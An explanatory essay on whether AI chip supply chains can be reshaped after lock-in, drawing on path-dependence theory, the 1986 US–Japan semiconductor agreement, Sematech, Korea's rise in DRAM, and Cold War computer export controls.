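# Whether chip supply chains and AI hardware can still be shaped after they have set

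## How a chip supply chain sets, and what it means to shape one late

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models. The most common kind is the graphics processor, or GPU. Making one requires companies in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and at several steps only one, two or three companies in the world can meet the standard of the newest chips. This supply chain developed over about forty years, mostly through decisions about calculators, personal computers and telephones. Governments now want to change parts of it. The United States restricts which chips and chipmaking machines China may buy, China funds domestic replacements, and several governments subsidise factories in their own countries. These are late interventions, meaning laws, subsidies, bans or rival products that aim to change an arrangement after most users and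 suppliers have committed to it. How much they can achieve depends on what makes the arrangement hard to change.

### From design software to data centre

Engineers at a design company such as Nvidia begin an AI chip by describing in code what its circuits must do. Electronic design automation software turns the description into a layout of tens of billions of transistors and checks it for faults. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so, like most designers of advanced processors, it sends the finished layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, trace this division of labour to 1987, when Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) became the first contract chipmaker, with $100 million from Taiwan's government towards its plant.

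The foundry prints the layout on silicon discs, called wafers, by lithography, which projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest layers need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and coarser layers need deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Between printings, other machines etch, coat and clean the wafer, and the fab (chip factory) repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. Meanwhile, a memory maker stacks thin memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. A packaging plant sets the processor and memory side by side on a shared base with very fine wiring. Server makers mount the packages on boards, and a cloud company or AI developer installs thousands of the servers in a data centre.

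TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9%, China's SMIC 5.4%, Taiwan's UMC 3.9% and the American company GlobalFoundries 3.2%. Another research firm, IDC (2026), expected TSMC's share to reach 44% this year on a broader count that includes chips companies such as Intel make for their own products. Both counts cover more than AI chips, since foundries also make phone processors and power-management parts.

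| Step | Main suppliers at the leading edge | How concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Three companies sell most of it |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and others | More than three, with Nvidia well ahead |
| DUV lithography machines | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Three |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | One |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Three; TSMC has 72.5% of all foundry revenue |
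| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with other packaging firms taking overflow | One dominant supplier |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others | More than three, a few of them very large |

The memory row reflects the older business of making DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. HBM consists of DRAM dies, and Bown and Wang found that the same three companies made nearly all of the world's DRAM in 2024.

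A chokepoint is a step that so few firms can perform that denying access to it stops the rest of the supply chain. EUV lithography is the clearest example, because fabs can buy the machines from only one supplier.

### Path dependence and lock-in

Most of the terms economists use for such arrangements come from two writers of the 1980s. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if remote events, including accidents, can have an important influence on its outcome. His example was the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine around 1870 to stop the typebars from jamming. By the 1890s rival machines had no typebars that could jam, but their makers adopted his layout anyway. The early lead that decided the outcome was small, perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States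 at the start of the 1880s.

David gave three reasons why it was enough. A keyboard was useful only with typists who knew it (he called this technical interrelatedness), the whole system grew cheaper to use as more people joined it, and typists could not easily unlearn their training. He also noticed that typewriter makers, unlike typists, could switch layouts cheaply, so they changed their machines to suit the typists.

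Here, path dependence means that earlier choices make some later choices cheaper and others more expensive. Lock-in is path dependence strong enough that users stay with an option even when another would serve them as well or better.

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, turned the idea into a small model, and a version with simple numbers shows why timing matters so much. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to be type R or type S. An R-buyer gets 10 + nA from technology A and 8 + nB from technology B, where nA and nB are the numbers of earlier buyers of each technology. An S-buyer gets 8 + nA from A and 10 + nB from B. Each sale therefore makes that technology worth one unit more to later buyers.

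At first R-buyers choose A and S-buyers choose B, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each sale, with equal odds. Once A leads by more than 2, however, 8 + nA exceeds 10 + nB, and S-buyers choose A too. From then on every sale goes to A. Likewise, R-buyers switch to B once B leads by more than 2. The note *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the threshold as the S-buyer's natural preference for B divided by the value that each earlier sale adds, which here is 2 divided by 1. If buyers who find the two equal follow their own taste, one technology locks in after nine sales on average, and nobody can predict which.

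A government can try to reverse the result by subsidizing B. To win back the next S-buyer, the subsidy must exceed the lead minus 2, which means more than 1 at a lead of 3 and more than 18 at a lead of 20. R-buyers would still choose A, so on average the lead would stop growing but not shrink. To win every buyer, the subsidy must exceed the lead *plus* 2. Starting from a lead of 20, locking in B takes 23 consecutive sales. The subsidy is a little over 22 for the first sale and falls by one unit with each sale after it, for a total of a little over 253. Before the first sale, locking in B would have taken three sales and a total of a little over 3.

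Arthur concluded that under increasing returns, a small subsidy to the losing technology has no lasting effect, while a large one can tip the whole market the other way. A government might want a second source to hold, say, a fifth of the market, but the market in this model never settles at such a split. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), makes the milder claim that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily change a path once the economy has locked in to it.

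### When is a locked-in outcome a mistake?

Those numbers don't show that A was the wrong choice. The two technologies are symmetric, so a market locked in to B would have served its buyers equally well. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1995) argue that writers on lock-in confuse three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that an early choice binds later ones, which may do no harm. The second is that the choice turns out badly, although nobody could have known better at the time. The strongest is that people knew of a better option, could feasibly have reached it, and still failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the last as a real market failure, and they consider it rare.

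Their reason is that someone can usually profit from correcting the error. They adapt an example of Arthur's in which A pays the first adopter 10 and B pays 4, but B becomes better once enough people have joined. In their version, A and B are sites competing for firms. If 100 firms will eventually come, the owner of site A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting the early ones, and the owner of site B could spend up to 2,090. The owner of B can therefore outbid the owner of A, provided that someone does own B and foresees what it will be worth.

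The critics also cite video recorders as a counterexample to the keyboard. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format, which had a longer playing time, in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Although compatibility had strong benefits in this market, Sony's head start did not save it from a product that buyers liked better. The dispute was never fully settled. David answered in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that the policy implications of his idea were subtler than the critics had presumed. Liebowitz and Margolis (2013) restated their challenge in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*, after lock-in arguments had reached the courts in the Microsoft antitrust case.

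For chips, the objection is strong up to a point. Companies with a great deal of money own nearly every step of the chain, and if making advanced chips outside Taiwan were simply cheaper, one of them would probably have done it by now. But governments seldom worry about the buyer's costs. Bown and Wang describe a fear that chipmaking has become too concentrated geographically, so that a drought, an epidemic or a blockade in one place would stop production everywhere. A chip buyer who saves money by ordering from Taiwan bears only a small part of that risk, so an arrangement can suit everyone who chose it and still harm people who did not. Whether this is a failure in the strict sense depends on whether a feasible remedy costs less than the harm, which has to be estimated case by case. A government that sets out to hold back a rival is accepting a loss of trade in return for security, rather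 than correcting a market error.

### The problem of timing

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave the standard explanation of why governments wait to intervene when acting early would be much easier. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much has been built around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control, and it is now usually known as the Collingridge dilemma.

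In 1987, $100 million helped to found TSMC, a new kind of company. In the first nine months of 2026, TSMC spent $40.64 billion on plant and equipment, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Any government could have afforded the earlier sum, but nobody in 1987 could have known that contract chipmaking in Taiwan would supply the world's AI processors. The comparison also makes early action look better than it is, because it leaves out the young chip companies that governments backed and that failed.

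Collingridge's dilemma does not account for the leverage that a concentrated chip supply chain gives governments. The concentration is hard to undo, but it also makes bans more effective, because a ban on one supplier's product works only while the buyer has no other supplier. A late intervention may therefore have more power than an early one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) applies this to devices built into AI chips that would meter or limit their use. Ansari cites an earlier estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such devices, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips carried them. Ansari judges that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes such a scheme practical is about as long, and shrinking.

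The shrinking of the window Ansari describes is hard to see at the foundry step, where TSMC's share rose by 2.3 percentage points in the year to mid-2026. But a separate Chinese supply chain that was good enough for Chinese buyers could weaken the hold without lowering that share much, so the share is a poor measure of how much time is left.

### What holds chipmaking in place

Arthur's model uses one number, the count of earlier buyers, to represent everything that makes a leader more attractive. In chipmaking, a leader's advantage has several sources, and money can change some of them more easily than others.

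One is learning by doing. Early batches from a new process contain many faulty chips, and the yield (the share that works) rises as engineers find the causes. The company with the most orders gets the most practice. Orders also fund the next process, where engineers have to start learning again.

Investment in plant also makes a chip supply chain hard to change. Bown and Wang put the cost of a new leading-edge fab at about $20 billion, and the fab is worth little for any other purpose. Liebowitz and Margolis describe how such costs can protect an established producer even without network effects. The owner of an existing plant will keep running it as long as the price covers operating costs, whereas a newcomer needs a price that also covers the building and machines. The established producer can thus survive at prices that would ruin an entrant, even if the entrant's plant is somewhat better.

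Software also makes it harder for buyers to switch chips. Much AI code was first written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a customer who changes chips has to adapt and retest it. David described a similar asymmetry in typewriting, where it was easier to convert the machines than to retrain the typists. This suggests that a rival chipmaker may do better to fit its chips to existing code than to ask programmers to start over.

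Tacit skill, which people learn from practice and cannot fully write down, is harder to move than any of these. It is held by teams that work near one another. Bown and Wang attribute Silicon Valley's success to such clusters, where workers carry ideas from firm to firm and all the firms draw on the same pool of specialists, toolmakers and demanding customers. Average costs fall for the whole district as it grows, and a firm that leaves cannot take that advantage with it.

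A subsidy can pay for a building and its machines within a few years, but it cannot directly raise yields, which depend on a flow of orders, or create a cluster, which depends on many firms deciding to come. The practical way to judge a subsidised fab is therefore by its yields and orders after it opens.

### What the model leaves out

Arthur deliberately kept his model simple. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut prices to win early customers, which is the gap that Liebowitz and Margolis exploit. Buyers purchase only once, cannot wait, and ignore what later buyers will do, although Arthur thought that expectations would usually make lock-in worse.

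The model also assumes that returns rise without limit. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from learning eventually run out, and that popularity can even make a technology less attractive if it drives up the price of scarce inputs. Something like this is happening at TSMC. IDC reported that the company had raised wafer prices by more than 5%, that its 3-nanometre lines were full, and that packaging orders were spilling over. Customers turn to competitors when a fab is full, so while the shortage lasts, TSMC's size works partly against it, and a second supplier has a chance to win those customers without a government subsidy.

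The largest omission from this account is new product generations. Every two or three years the leading foundries introduce a new process, and a designer has to redo much of a chip's layout to use it, even when staying with the same foundry. Changing suppliers adds the least cost at that point, so the choice of supplier partly reopens. An attempt to shape the supply chain can therefore come late in a generation as well as late in the industry's history.

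The newest generation, which the industry calls 2-nanometre, is an early test of the model. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), while the first device from TSMC's process was not due until the third. Samsung's share of foundry revenue still slipped from 6.5% to 5.9% between the first and second quarters, and TSMC's 2-nanometre process grew from 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter to 8% in the third. UDN's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026), which carries a separate count by Counterpoint Research, reports that raising the yield of its 2-nanometre process was still one of Samsung's main goals. The choice reopened and gave the challengers a chance, as a simple reading of the model suggests, but TSMC's accumulated skill and customers seem to have carried over. This evidence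 is thin, because customers commit to a process years before they ship a product, so revenue in 2026 mostly reflects older decisions. Intel's first 2-nanometre device was also one of its own processors, which foundry shares do not count.

A ban also works differently from the subsidies in the model. If A is ahead by 20 and a government forbids its sale to S-buyers, they turn to B at once, and each is 18 units worse off than with A. But each purchase also adds one to nB, and the ban gives the buyers' own supplier customers, practice and revenue that it could not have won in open competition. Domestic substitution, the replacement of imported technology with home-made technology, works this way, so a ban that hurts a rival now can strengthen it later.

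### Judging a late intervention

We can compare interventions as different as a trade agreement, an export ban and a factory subsidy by asking four questions about each: how the arrangement set, who intervened and when, what changed and how fast, and what would probably have happened without the intervention.

The last is the hardest, because an intervention and its supposed effect often have a common cause or merely happen at about the same time. China's three largest foundries together had 8.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7% in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). The United States imposed wide restrictions on chip exports to China in October 2022, and the AI boom began within weeks. The boom sent most new spending to the most advanced processes, where TSMC was already strongest, and UDN's article attributes the decline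 to that shift in demand. American controls on chipmaking machines may be part of the reason that Chinese foundries could not follow demand to those processes, but market share alone cannot show how much each contributed. Even while the combined share was falling, SMIC's sales rose by 20% in a single quarter. Better evidence comes from plans that firms announced before the intervention, trends already under way, and comparable firms or countries that it did not affect.

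An intervention also has to face a test that fits its aim, and governments pursue at least three aims under the same heading.

Some want to delay a rival. They succeed if the rival's manufacturing is some years behind where it would have been without the policy. The rival may eventually catch up without the policy having failed, provided the benefits of the delay outweighed the policy's drawbacks. A chokepoint is nearly essential, and so is the absence of foreign availability, which is the buyer's ability to get a comparable product from a country that does not restrict its export.

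Others want to redirect production, usually towards their own territory. The first new fab is little evidence that they have succeeded, since any government can buy one. A better sign is whether companies keep building and ordering there after the subsidy ends. In the model's terms, the subsidy has to last until the new site can keep its lead without it. A programme that ends sooner will have spent a lot of money for a few sales.

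The remaining aim is to restore a lost dependence, which is much harder than breaking one. A government that has cut a customer off may later allow sales again because it would rather have that customer buy its products than build up a competitor. In Arthur's model, if A still leads by 20 when the ban ends, S-buyers gain 18 units by coming back, so they return with their next purchase. But the model leaves out the ban's effect on later choices and the possibility of another ban. A buyer who expects to lose access again will count that risk against A, and the buyer's government may forbid the return whatever the buyer prefers. Either can outweigh a large technical lead.

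## Memory chips: the 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan

American companies' share of the world DRAM market fell from about 70% in 1978 to about 20% in 1986. Over the same years the Japanese share rose from under 30% to 75%, according to Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996). The United States government then tried to change this by negotiating minimum prices for Japanese chips and a target for foreign sales in Japan, imposing tariffs when results came slowly, and paying about half the budget of a research consortium. By 2000 four companies, none of them Japanese, supplied 80% of the DRAM market. Two were South Korean, one was American and one was German.

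### How Japanese companies took the lead

DRAM suited newcomers because chips from different makers were almost interchangeable and fairly simple to design, so success depended on making very large numbers of them with few faults. A new generation also arrived about every three years. The 16K chip, which stores about 16,000 bits, appeared in 1976, followed by the 64K in 1979, the 256K in 1982 and the 1M in 1985. Once a new chip stored each bit as cheaply as the old one, demand for the old one could vanish within months.

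Japanese chipmakers had a large market at home. Consumer electronics accounted for 47% of Japan's chip demand in 1984, compared with 8% in the United States. Companies such as NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba made both the chips and the products that used them. Banks in the same business groups lent them money to expand through downturns, when smaller American companies had to cut back. Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, also points to a government programme that pooled basic research between 1976 and 1979, and to the high American interest rates of the early 1980s, which made borrowing expensive and pushed up the dollar.

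Few Japanese chips went to the United States, where they made up only 9.8% of the chips bought in 1986 and about 20% of the DRAM. But DRAM had a single world price, so Japanese makers could win customers in any country only by lowering the price worldwide. An ordinary American tariff would therefore have done little for American producers, many of whom also imported chips from their own plants abroad.

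### The learning curve

A popular explanation for Japan's lead was the learning curve, the fall in unit cost as a company's total past output grows. In chipmaking, most of this fall comes from better yields. Irwin and Klenow (1994) report in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that experience can cut the share of faulty chips from as much as 90% to under 10%. If the cost of processing a wafer stays the same, a maker that gets nine good chips where it used to get one cuts the cost of each good chip by almost 90%.

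Economists usually state the learning curve as the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output. If the fall is 20%, the unit cost after Q chips is the cost of the first chip times Q to the power −0.32, because 2 to the power −0.32 is 0.8. A company that has made eight times as many chips as a rival on the same curve is three doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the rival's. The industry more often quoted a fall of 28%, which would put the larger company's unit cost at about 37% of its rival's. Irwin and Klenow traced the 28% figure to average prices between 1964 and 1975, and prices can fall because profit margins shrink as well as because costs fall.

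Learning also complicates the charge of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the home price. Each chip a company makes lowers the cost of its later chips, so the real cost of a chip is its production cost minus the present value of those later savings. Early in a chip generation, a company may therefore sell below its current production cost because doing so is most profitable, even if it has no plan to drive rivals out of business.

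### How long a head start lasts

A lead of this kind could lock in a winner if rivals learned nothing from it and it carried over to the next chip. Irwin and Klenow tested both conditions on quarterly shipments by 32 companies, covering seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. They had no cost figures for individual companies, so they inferred costs from prices. They assumed that makers of an identical product compete by choosing how much to produce, so a maker's margin depends on its market share and on how strongly buyers respond to price. Their central assumption was that a 1% price rise cuts purchases by 1.8%, which puts the marginal cost of a maker with 18% of the market 10% below the price. They then estimated how this cost fell with the past output of the company itself, of other companies in its country and of companies abroad.

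Cost fell by about 20% on average each time a company's production experience doubled. A chip made by another company added about 30% as much to that experience as one of its own, and it did not seem to matter whether the other company was domestic or foreign. Irwin and Klenow did not find that Japanese companies learned faster than others.

This makes a head start worth much less than in the simple example. Suppose the leader has made 8 million chips, the follower 1 million and the rest of the world 20 million. If a chip made by another company adds 30% as much experience as one of a company's own, the leader has experience equivalent to 14.3 million chips and the follower to 9.4 million. The leader's unit cost is then about 87% of the follower's, compared with 51% in the simple example.

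Experience with one generation of chips also did little to help companies make the next. Irwin and Klenow found an appreciable effect in only two of the seven cases they tested, the moves from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M chips. In the later case, making a 256K chip added only about 13% as much useful experience as making a 1M chip. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven companies entered the market and five left. This evidence suggests that each generation reopens the market to new companies, and that a lead a government buys for its companies may last for one product cycle of three to five years.

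That conclusion probably goes a little too far. Four companies (NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Texas Instruments) made all seven generations, so something carried over even if production experience mostly did not. Capital and engineering staff are the obvious candidates. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, also found pervasive learning between generations of EPROM, a memory chip that keeps its data when the power is off. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on yields rather than to volume itself. A company good at such work could apply that skill to each new chip, and its past output would not measure that skill.

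### The agreement and the tariffs

In June 1985, during a deep slump in the chip market, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represented American chipmakers, filed a complaint under Section 301, a trade law that lets the US government retaliate against unfair foreign practices. American chipmakers had little more than 10% of the Japanese market, even though Japan had removed its import quotas and cut its tariffs. Micron then accused Japanese companies of dumping 64K DRAMs, and Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor brought a similar case over EPROMs. The Reagan administration took the unusual step of opening a third case itself, over DRAMs of 256K and above. American agencies found dumping and injury in each case, so duties would follow unless the two governments made a deal.

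The two governments reached an agreement in July 1986. To avoid antidumping duties, Japanese companies accepted what amounted to price floors in the American market, which the Commerce Department set from estimates of their costs. The Japanese government also promised to stop the companies from dumping chips in other countries. In a secret side letter, it acknowledged that the American industry expected to reach 20% of the Japanese market within five years. The official count later used to track this share included all foreign chips, not just American ones.

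Results came slowly. Japanese companies had no easy way to coordinate a cut in their sales to other countries, and Japanese buyers did not rush to order American chips. On March 27, 1987, President Reagan announced tariffs of 100% on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers and televisions. It was the first such action against Japan since the Second World War, though the goods made up less than 0.4% of American imports from Japan. Bown attributes $135 million of the total to dumping in other countries and $165 million to lack of access to the Japanese market. The Japanese government then persuaded its companies to reduce output, and the United States phased out some of the tariffs by November but kept those related to market access until 1991. The foreign share of the Japanese chip market reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992 and fluctuated afterwards.

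Irwin and Klenow's data suggest that, roughly measured, the price floors and production cuts had about the same effect from the third quarter of 1987 as a 25% rise in Japanese producers' costs for 64K and 256K chips. For the 1M chip, which was just entering production, the effect was equivalent to a rise of only about 6%. The intervention therefore had more effect on chips halfway through their product lives than on the new generation, where the next round of competition would begin if experience carries over poorly from one generation to the next.

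American computer makers bore much of the cost. Chips had grown from 6.4% of the value of computer equipment in 1982 to 15% in 1986, and DRAM prices rose sharply in 1988 as demand for computers recovered. In 1989, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a group to lobby against the agreement. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, urged President George Bush not to renew it, arguing that protection would make American companies less competitive. The 1991 version dropped the antidumping provisions and made the 20% target formal. By then some Japanese chipmakers had used the extra profit from higher prices to pay for research and factories for the next generation of chips, although the agreement was meant to restrain them.

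### Sematech

Fourteen American companies founded the research consortium Sematech in August 1987 to improve their manufacturing methods, and the Defense Department paid about half of the consortium's budget of roughly $200 million a year. Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and lent engineers to a shared site in Austin, Texas. Sematech did not sell chips, but its first target was to show that it could produce 4-megabit DRAMs and a smaller, faster kind of memory in factory quantities (Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, 1989). By 1991 more than half of its budget went to projects with companies that built chipmaking equipment.

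Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared research spending at 71 American companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for lasting differences between companies, for the year and for each company's age. Membership in Sematech was associated with a fall in research spending of roughly 1.4% of sales, or about $300 million a year based on the $20.7 billion in sales that members in the sample had in 1991. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members had mainly stopped duplicating one another's work. Companies have a strong incentive to make that saving without public money, so the subsidy would have been easier to defend if it had led members to do more research that also benefits others.

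Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the results. When they reran one published estimate, a saving of about 1% of sales, it shrank to almost nothing. The version that gave large companies more weight still showed a saving of about 1.5%, even when they included only makers of integrated circuits. So the saving looks real for the large members but doubtful as an average across companies.

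Flamm and Wang also rejected the conclusion about subsidies. Joint research can reduce spending by cutting duplication, but it can also increase spending by making some of a company's own follow-up projects cheap enough to be worth starting. A net fall in spending shows only that the first effect was larger. After government funding ended in 1996, members paid more than they had before. They evidently found Sematech useful, although this also suggests that they could have paid for more of it themselves from the start.

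### The rise of Korean memory makers

By the time the agreement began to work, most American companies other than Micron and Texas Instruments had left the DRAM business. Higher prices gave them little reason to return, because they would have had to build plants and raise yields while relying on a price that the two governments might stop supporting. Companies already committed to DRAM were better placed to benefit.

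Samsung was one of them. It decided to make DRAM in 1983 and licensed technology from Micron. The South Korean government backed Samsung and Hyundai with subsidised credit, Bown and Wang note, and South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from 6% in 1987 to 16% in 1999. The share jumped from about 8% in 1988 to 15% in 1989, but the United States changed how it classified imports between those two years, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

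Samsung decided to enter the DRAM market three years before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused that decision. But it held back the largest suppliers and raised the price just as Korean companies were becoming able to supply chips. Bown judges that this arguably sped up their entry. The learning estimates make that plausible, because a newcomer could learn from foreign producers' output and faced only a small handicap at the start of a new chip generation. Without the agreement, Samsung would probably still have become a large DRAM maker, but more slowly and with heavier early losses. By 1992 Micron, which had sold Samsung a licence, was asking the American government for protection from Samsung.

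Bown and Wang's ranking of the ten largest chip companies by sales shows how far the industry moved.

| Home of the company | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Japan | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| South Korea | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Taiwan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Europe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four of the seven American companies in the 2020 ranking (Qualcomm, Broadcom, Nvidia and Apple) designed chips and had other companies manufacture them. The ranking omits companies such as IBM that made chips only for their own use.

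### What revived the American industry?

American chip companies' profits began to recover in 1988, when Sematech was only a few months old and its research was too new to have changed manufacturing much. In their study of Sematech, Irwin and Klenow name three more likely causes of the recovery: the fall of the dollar, the trade agreement and the declining importance of memory compared with microprocessors.

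The exchange rate probably explains a good part of the timing of the recovery. The strong dollar had made Japanese chips cheap in America and American chips expensive abroad, and its fall reversed both effects. But the weaker dollar helped American memory and processors alike, and most American companies still stayed out of DRAM, so something else must explain which products recovered.

Demand is the better explanation for that. In 1984 data processing already accounted for 44% of American chip use, so computer companies were American chipmakers' main customers when personal computers spread. A processor is also harder to replace than a memory chip, because programs written for one design will not run on another without changes. As more of the value of electronics moved into software, companies skilled in design and programming gained an advantage over those skilled in high-volume manufacturing.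 The US government had aimed its policy at memory, and this shift would very likely have happened without that policy.

Japan's long slump began after share and land prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s, too late to have started the American recovery. But it may well explain why Japanese chipmakers did not respond to Korean competition as they once had to American competition. Their advantage in downturns had rested on patient lending by affiliated banks, and those banks were now in trouble.

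There is a stronger case for crediting the agreement with two narrower results. The first is that foreign companies' share of the Japanese market roughly doubled, although the weaker dollar and demand for American processors would have produced some of that increase anyway. The second is that Micron survived. In 1989, with the price provisions still in force, it earned $106 million on sales of $446 million, a margin of almost 24%, compared with 12.5% at Intel and 4.5% at Texas Instruments. The boom in computer demand was partly responsible, so nobody can say how much of that profit came from the agreement. But Micron sold only memory, so it had no other business to carry it through a longer price war. It is now the only American company among the three main DRAM makers.

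## Computers: export controls from the Cold War to the early 2000s

In 1984, two years before their chip agreement, the United States and Japan agreed to restrict sales of their fastest computers to other countries. The accord extended an older Western system that had kept computers from the Soviet Union since the start of the Cold War. Both arrangements depended on a few suppliers refusing to sell, and both came under strain when ordinary commercial machines became as fast as the restricted ones.

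### CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Its members met in Paris, kept a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's sales, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress. That veto removed most foreign availability, meaning a Soviet buyer's option of going to a British or French company after an American one had refused to sell.

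Until the mid-1980s the restrictions covered nearly every computer. American companies needed the Commerce Department's approval for each sale, and the department's strictness varied with politics. The Ford administration let Control Data sell large machines to the Soviet oil and gas industries, while the Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled several high-end sales, partly over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Personal computers made such wide coverage impractical, because manufacturers around the world were selling millions of them through many dealers. In January 1985 the Commerce Department freed the first group of personal computers for export, including IBM's PC-XT.

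Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) judged in *Building on the Basics* that the controls on fast computers had worked better than anyone could reasonably have expected, since there were few known cases of covert purchase. This is good evidence that the machines did not reach the Soviet Union, but it doesn't show how much faster Soviet computing would have developed with them.

### The Soviet copy of the IBM System/360

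IBM announced the System/360 in 1964 as a family of small and large computers that could all run the same programs. At the end of the 1960s the Soviet leadership decided to build a compatible family, the Unified System, with its Eastern European allies. The main attraction was that compatible machines could run the programs IBM and its customers had already written, whereas the various Soviet designs had few programs and could not share them. In Arthur's terms, the planners chose the technology that already had the most users, although they could not freely buy it. Some leading Soviet designers objected because the plan would draw money and engineers away from their own machines.

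Copying took time because engineers had to obtain a machine or its documents, work out the design and adapt it to Soviet parts before a factory could start production. The first Unified System models appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced its next family, the System/370. CoCom controls lengthened each round of copying because the engineers could not order the machine, its spare parts and a service contract as a Western customer would.

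Soviet institutes also kept designing their own fast computers. These are better evidence of what caused the lag, because copying cannot explain their weakness. The most powerful one to enter series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, reached 94 million calculations a second with ten processors. The American Cray-1 of 1976 had a peak of 160 million with one. Goodman and colleagues link the Soviet reliance on many processors to a weak microelectronics industry that could not make single processors of world standard. The institutes tried an unusually wide range of designs but seldom produced a machine that met Soviet users' needs.

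India also lacked advanced chip factories, and the Cray that its weather bureau installed in 1986 came with safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers responded by building their own machine, the Param 8600, from commercially available Western processors. In 1992 its peak speed was 1.5 billion calculations a second, compared with 400 million for the Galaxy-II that China completed that year. Denying India a finished computer therefore achieved little while it could still buy the parts. The Soviet Union could not easily buy such parts for most of the Cold War, so controls on components and chipmaking equipment probably hurt it more than controls on computers did. Russian institutes began using Western processors around 1990, but their customers soon ran out of money, so their results can't be fairly compared with India's.

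Poor manufacturing was probably the largest cause of the lag. Central planning made it worse, since factories were rewarded for meeting output targets and their customers could not buy elsewhere. The decision to copy kept the mainstream machines years behind IBM, though it also gave Soviet users software they would otherwise have lacked. Without the controls, the Soviet Union could have imported a good part of what it needed, so its users would have been less far behind. Its own industry would probably not have been much stronger, and cheap imports might even have shrunk it. Factories like these would have left the Soviet bloc well behind even without CoCom, though McLoughlin and Fergusson treat the dismal state of the bloc's technology after 1989 as confirmation of CoCom's impact.

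### A limit measured in MTOPS

Under the 1984 accord, American and Japanese officials kept an informal list of the ten or so fastest computers. They later replaced the list with a numerical threshold, and from 1991 defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. They calculated this figure from the hardware alone, mainly from how many operations the processors could carry out each second, adjusted for the length of the numbers they handled. Buyers of faster machines had to accept safeguards, which varied in strictness by country and could include round-the-clock surveillance and inspection of the computer's activity records.

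Fixed performance limits quickly became outdated as computers improved. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limit because her company was building workstations that exceeded it. His administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS, Japan resisted, and the limit rose to 1,500 in February 1994. The new limit was slightly above the rating of a single-processor Cray C90 (1,437 MTOPS) and far below that of the 16-processor version (21,125 MTOPS).

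### The controllability framework

The Commerce and Defense departments sponsored the study by Goodman and colleagues to find a better basis for the limit. Their framework has three premises. Some important military task must require a fast computer, a country of concern must be able to carry out that task, and governments must be able to control the computers that task requires.

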